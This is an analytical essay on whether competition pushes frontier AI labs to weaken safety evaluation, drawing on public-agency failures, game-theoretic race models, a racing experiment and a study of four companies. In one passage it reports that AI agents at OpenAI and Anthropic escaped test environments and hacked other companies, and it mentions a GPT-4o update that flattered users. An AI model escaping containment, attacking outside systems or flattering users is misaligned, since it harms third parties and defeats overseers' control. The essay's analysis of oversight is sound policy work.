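Outsiders know little about how a lab decides that a model is ready, so they may draw on what they know about public agencies instead. This argument by analogy has three steps.

1. In public agencies, the evaluation bar fell where the person who owned the deadline could overrule the evaluator, the cost of delay was visible, and the cost of errors fell on other people.
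2. Frontier labs under competitive pressure share these features.
3. We should therefore expect their evaluation bars to fall as well.

The public record doesn't fully support the first step. Michigan had 26 months to build its fraud system and still tested it badly, while Ofqual ran large accuracy tests on a very tight schedule. The argument also leaves out that errors in Robodebt and the Michigan system brought in money, whereas a lab doesn't usually earn anything from a wrong answer. The flattering GPT-4o update is a partial exception, because trial users liked the fault.

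### How well the labs fit

Lab leaders can generally overrule their evaluators, and outsiders have no veto. On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies agreed with President Trump on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The agreement also covers internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It sets no penalties, so an auditor can embarrass a company but can't stop it. Leaders don't always overrule their evaluators, though. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, but the following year it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad test results.

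The cost of delay is visible. In November 2025 Google put Gemini 3 into products with billions of users on the day it launched. About two weeks later Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI had already expressed concern in its Charter about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025)). But a visible cost may still be small. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay.

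The premise that others bear the harm from errors is only partly true of labs. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers can leave after a bad experience, so the market gives a company some reason to protect them, but much less reason to protect people who never bought the product. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a lab worth $1 trillion that did $5 trillion of damage would not pay for most of it. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, favours compulsory insurance, but the distinction holds whether or not insurance is the remedy.

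### Differences that matter

Labs employ many skilled evaluators, whereas some public agencies had nobody who could test a model properly. That expertise helps avoid failures caused by ignorance, but it would not have prevented Robodebt's failure, because government lawyers had already identified the legal problem.

Labs can also withdraw a faulty model within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only while they run it on their own computers. Once a lab has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

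Other differences make labs more worrying than agencies. HMRC could spend months repairing its child benefit checks, but a lab that took that long would have rivals launching in the meantime, and that competition has no end date. One release can also reach hundreds of millions of people, and some of the harm may be permanent.

The public-sector cases also offer almost no guide to harm that begins inside a lab. Benefits software does nothing to claimants until an agency uses it on them, but AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other companies. The European Union's AI Office asked both labs for information in October (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic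 replies as probes loom*). But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If it doesn't, a lab may face less legal scrutiny for what happens before a release than for the release itself.

### No single task to be accurate at

A public agency makes decisions about identified people. It knows whom it has refused, those people may appeal, and an evaluator can compare each decision with the correct one. Checking Robodebt's calculations against a few dozen payslips would have exposed its errors.

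A general-purpose model has no equivalent set of payslips to check its output against. It writes software, drafts contracts and talks to people in distress, and most of these tasks have no single correct answer. Someone whose computer is attacked with the model's help has no decision to appeal and may never learn that a model was involved.

Scale makes the testing problem harder. Suppose a model has a billion conversations a day and gives seriously dangerous advice in one in a million. That would happen about 1,000 times a day, yet testers would need roughly three million realistic conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Automated tests can run that many, but a person or another program must then recognise the dangerous answer.

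Labs test frontier models for particular dangers and for the strength of their safeguards, because no single accuracy figure can serve as the bar. The public-sector lessons that carry over most easily are about procedure, such as writing down before a test what result would count as failing, and launching the same version that was tested.

### The race model

The theoretical argument that competition lowers safety predates today's labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

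A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because it replaces a rival's success with the team's own. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

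***s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)**, up to a maximum of 1.

That point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Adding teams reduces safety, because each team is then less likely to win and so has less to lose from making a win dangerous.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
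|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. If enmity between teams (*e*) falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster for five teams without this knowledge drops from 60 to 20 percent.

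Adding teams can still make the race safer when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own when skill matters little and enmity is low.

Labs publish test scores with each new model, so they are closest to the bottom row of the table. But the result is about knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't justify keeping safety tests secret. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

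The model fits a race to one decisive invention better than it fits a product launch. A lab that cuts a week of testing launches a week earlier, but it doesn't win everything and will compete again a few months later.

### Newer models disagree about restraint

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that competition can make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most mental work. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had dropped out, so a firm may as well try to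 win.

In the same model, a firm has a reason to slow down if it can convincingly commit to caution, because its rivals should then slow down as well. Gan (2026) is less hopeful in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months, but if only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway. Gan also expects the White House agreement not to slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed.

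These numbers aren't evidence that real labs race, because Gan assumes that they do. Gan sets the labs' sensitivity to competition at whatever level makes them spend half their computing power on research in the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no level of sensitivity produces that split.

Models also differ on whether fear of a catastrophe deters competitors from rushing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophe that would hit every competitor equally does not affect each one's choice between launching now and waiting, so making it worse deters nobody. But Tan also describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which competitors can keep to a safe pace if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. In that model, competitors choose before the race begins, while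 in Tan's they are already racing. We can't determine from the mathematics which situation the labs are in.

### People in a two-player race

An experiment can at least test whether people behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and told each to imagine running a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

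Only players who won or tied could have a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player with a 60 percent maximum who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Neither of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance held up. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict people's choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Most of the results imply that this group took more risks, although one caption states the reverse.

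They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This is consistent with the fear that one lab's shortcut leads to another's. But the researchers had planned to use a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being riskier than others. In that type of analysis, the increase was only about a third and fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

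The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

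More importantly, everyone in the experiment had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the size of the risk but not the amount of competition, so we can't tell whether people would have acted more safely without a rival. The unsafe choice would have paid more in each round even without a prize for winning. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas a lab may impose much of it on outsiders. That could make labs more reckless than the players, but labs also have boards, lawyers, reputations and months to think, which could make them more careful.

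### Four companies under pressure

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses public documents and news reports to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The comparison covers each company's formal ethics and safety structures, whether those structures could affect a launch, how strong the competition was, and what happened when staff raised concerns. Frimpong concludes that the structures at all four companies were visible but had much less influence over decisions. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression" and distinguishes it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show.

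The distinction is useful because a sincere safety team with no power to delay a launch would look adequate on paper. It also fits the public-sector cases in which a check existed but could not stop anything.

However, the study is weak evidence that competition causes the problem. Frimpong chose companies that were under competitive pressure and already had known controversies, so the study can't compare them with a company under little pressure or one whose safety team kept its authority. Some of the evidence also predates the race that followed ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For example, Google dismissed its ethics researchers Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021, which may show that oversight was weak before the pressure grew.

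The Microsoft case shows how hard the theory would be to disprove. Frimpong found less visible conflict there, but still counts the company as evidence that good structures are at risk. One researcher did all the coding, without interviews or internal records, and Frimpong acknowledges that someone else might have emphasised different events. Expert opinion is also limited as evidence. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, predicts that competition will push firms to release models they know are likely to do great harm, but it does not document such a release.

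### What would tell the accounts apart

Labs may test for less time because of pressure from rivals, because their tests have become more efficient, or because nobody requires longer testing. A rival's launch offers a way to separate these explanations because it increases the pressure on a particular day without making anyone's tests more efficient.

GPT-5.2 seems a good case for studying whether competition shortens safety testing. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, about three weeks after Gemini 3 and less than a month after OpenAI's previous model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came out that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably finished it before the code red. But customer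 trials mostly show whether a model is useful, not whether it is safe. Finding out whether Google's launch shortened the safety tests would require OpenAI's testing schedule from before the launch and a record of the testing it actually did.

Researchers could record planned and actual testing time for every release and compare releases from the same lab. If competition shortens testing, labs should cut more days from their plans when a rival launches during the tests. A rival launch after testing has ended can't have shortened it, so those cases serve as a check. If those tests were also shorter than planned, the cause is probably something else, such as labs routinely planning more testing than they do.

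Measuring whether a rival's launch shortens testing would take a lot of data. Suppose testing times typically vary by five working days and a rival's launch shortens them by two. Researchers would need about 100 releases with such a launch and 100 without one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Public records cover far fewer, so the labs would have to share their internal schedules.

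If labs write down their pass marks before testing, outsiders can also check whether a lab is more willing to launch a model that missed a pass mark when a rival is ahead. They could also count how many launch delays follow public incidents and how many follow faults that nobody outside the lab knew about. If nearly all delays follow public incidents, fear of bad publicity is probably doing more than the tests to maintain the evaluation bar.

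A compulsory waiting period for every lab would be another way to test whether lack of time is the obstacle. If labs used the extra weeks to run evaluations they had previously skipped, it probably was. If they left the model idle until the wait ended, they would resemble the Home Office, which had a year to repeat its asylum pilot but published no second one.
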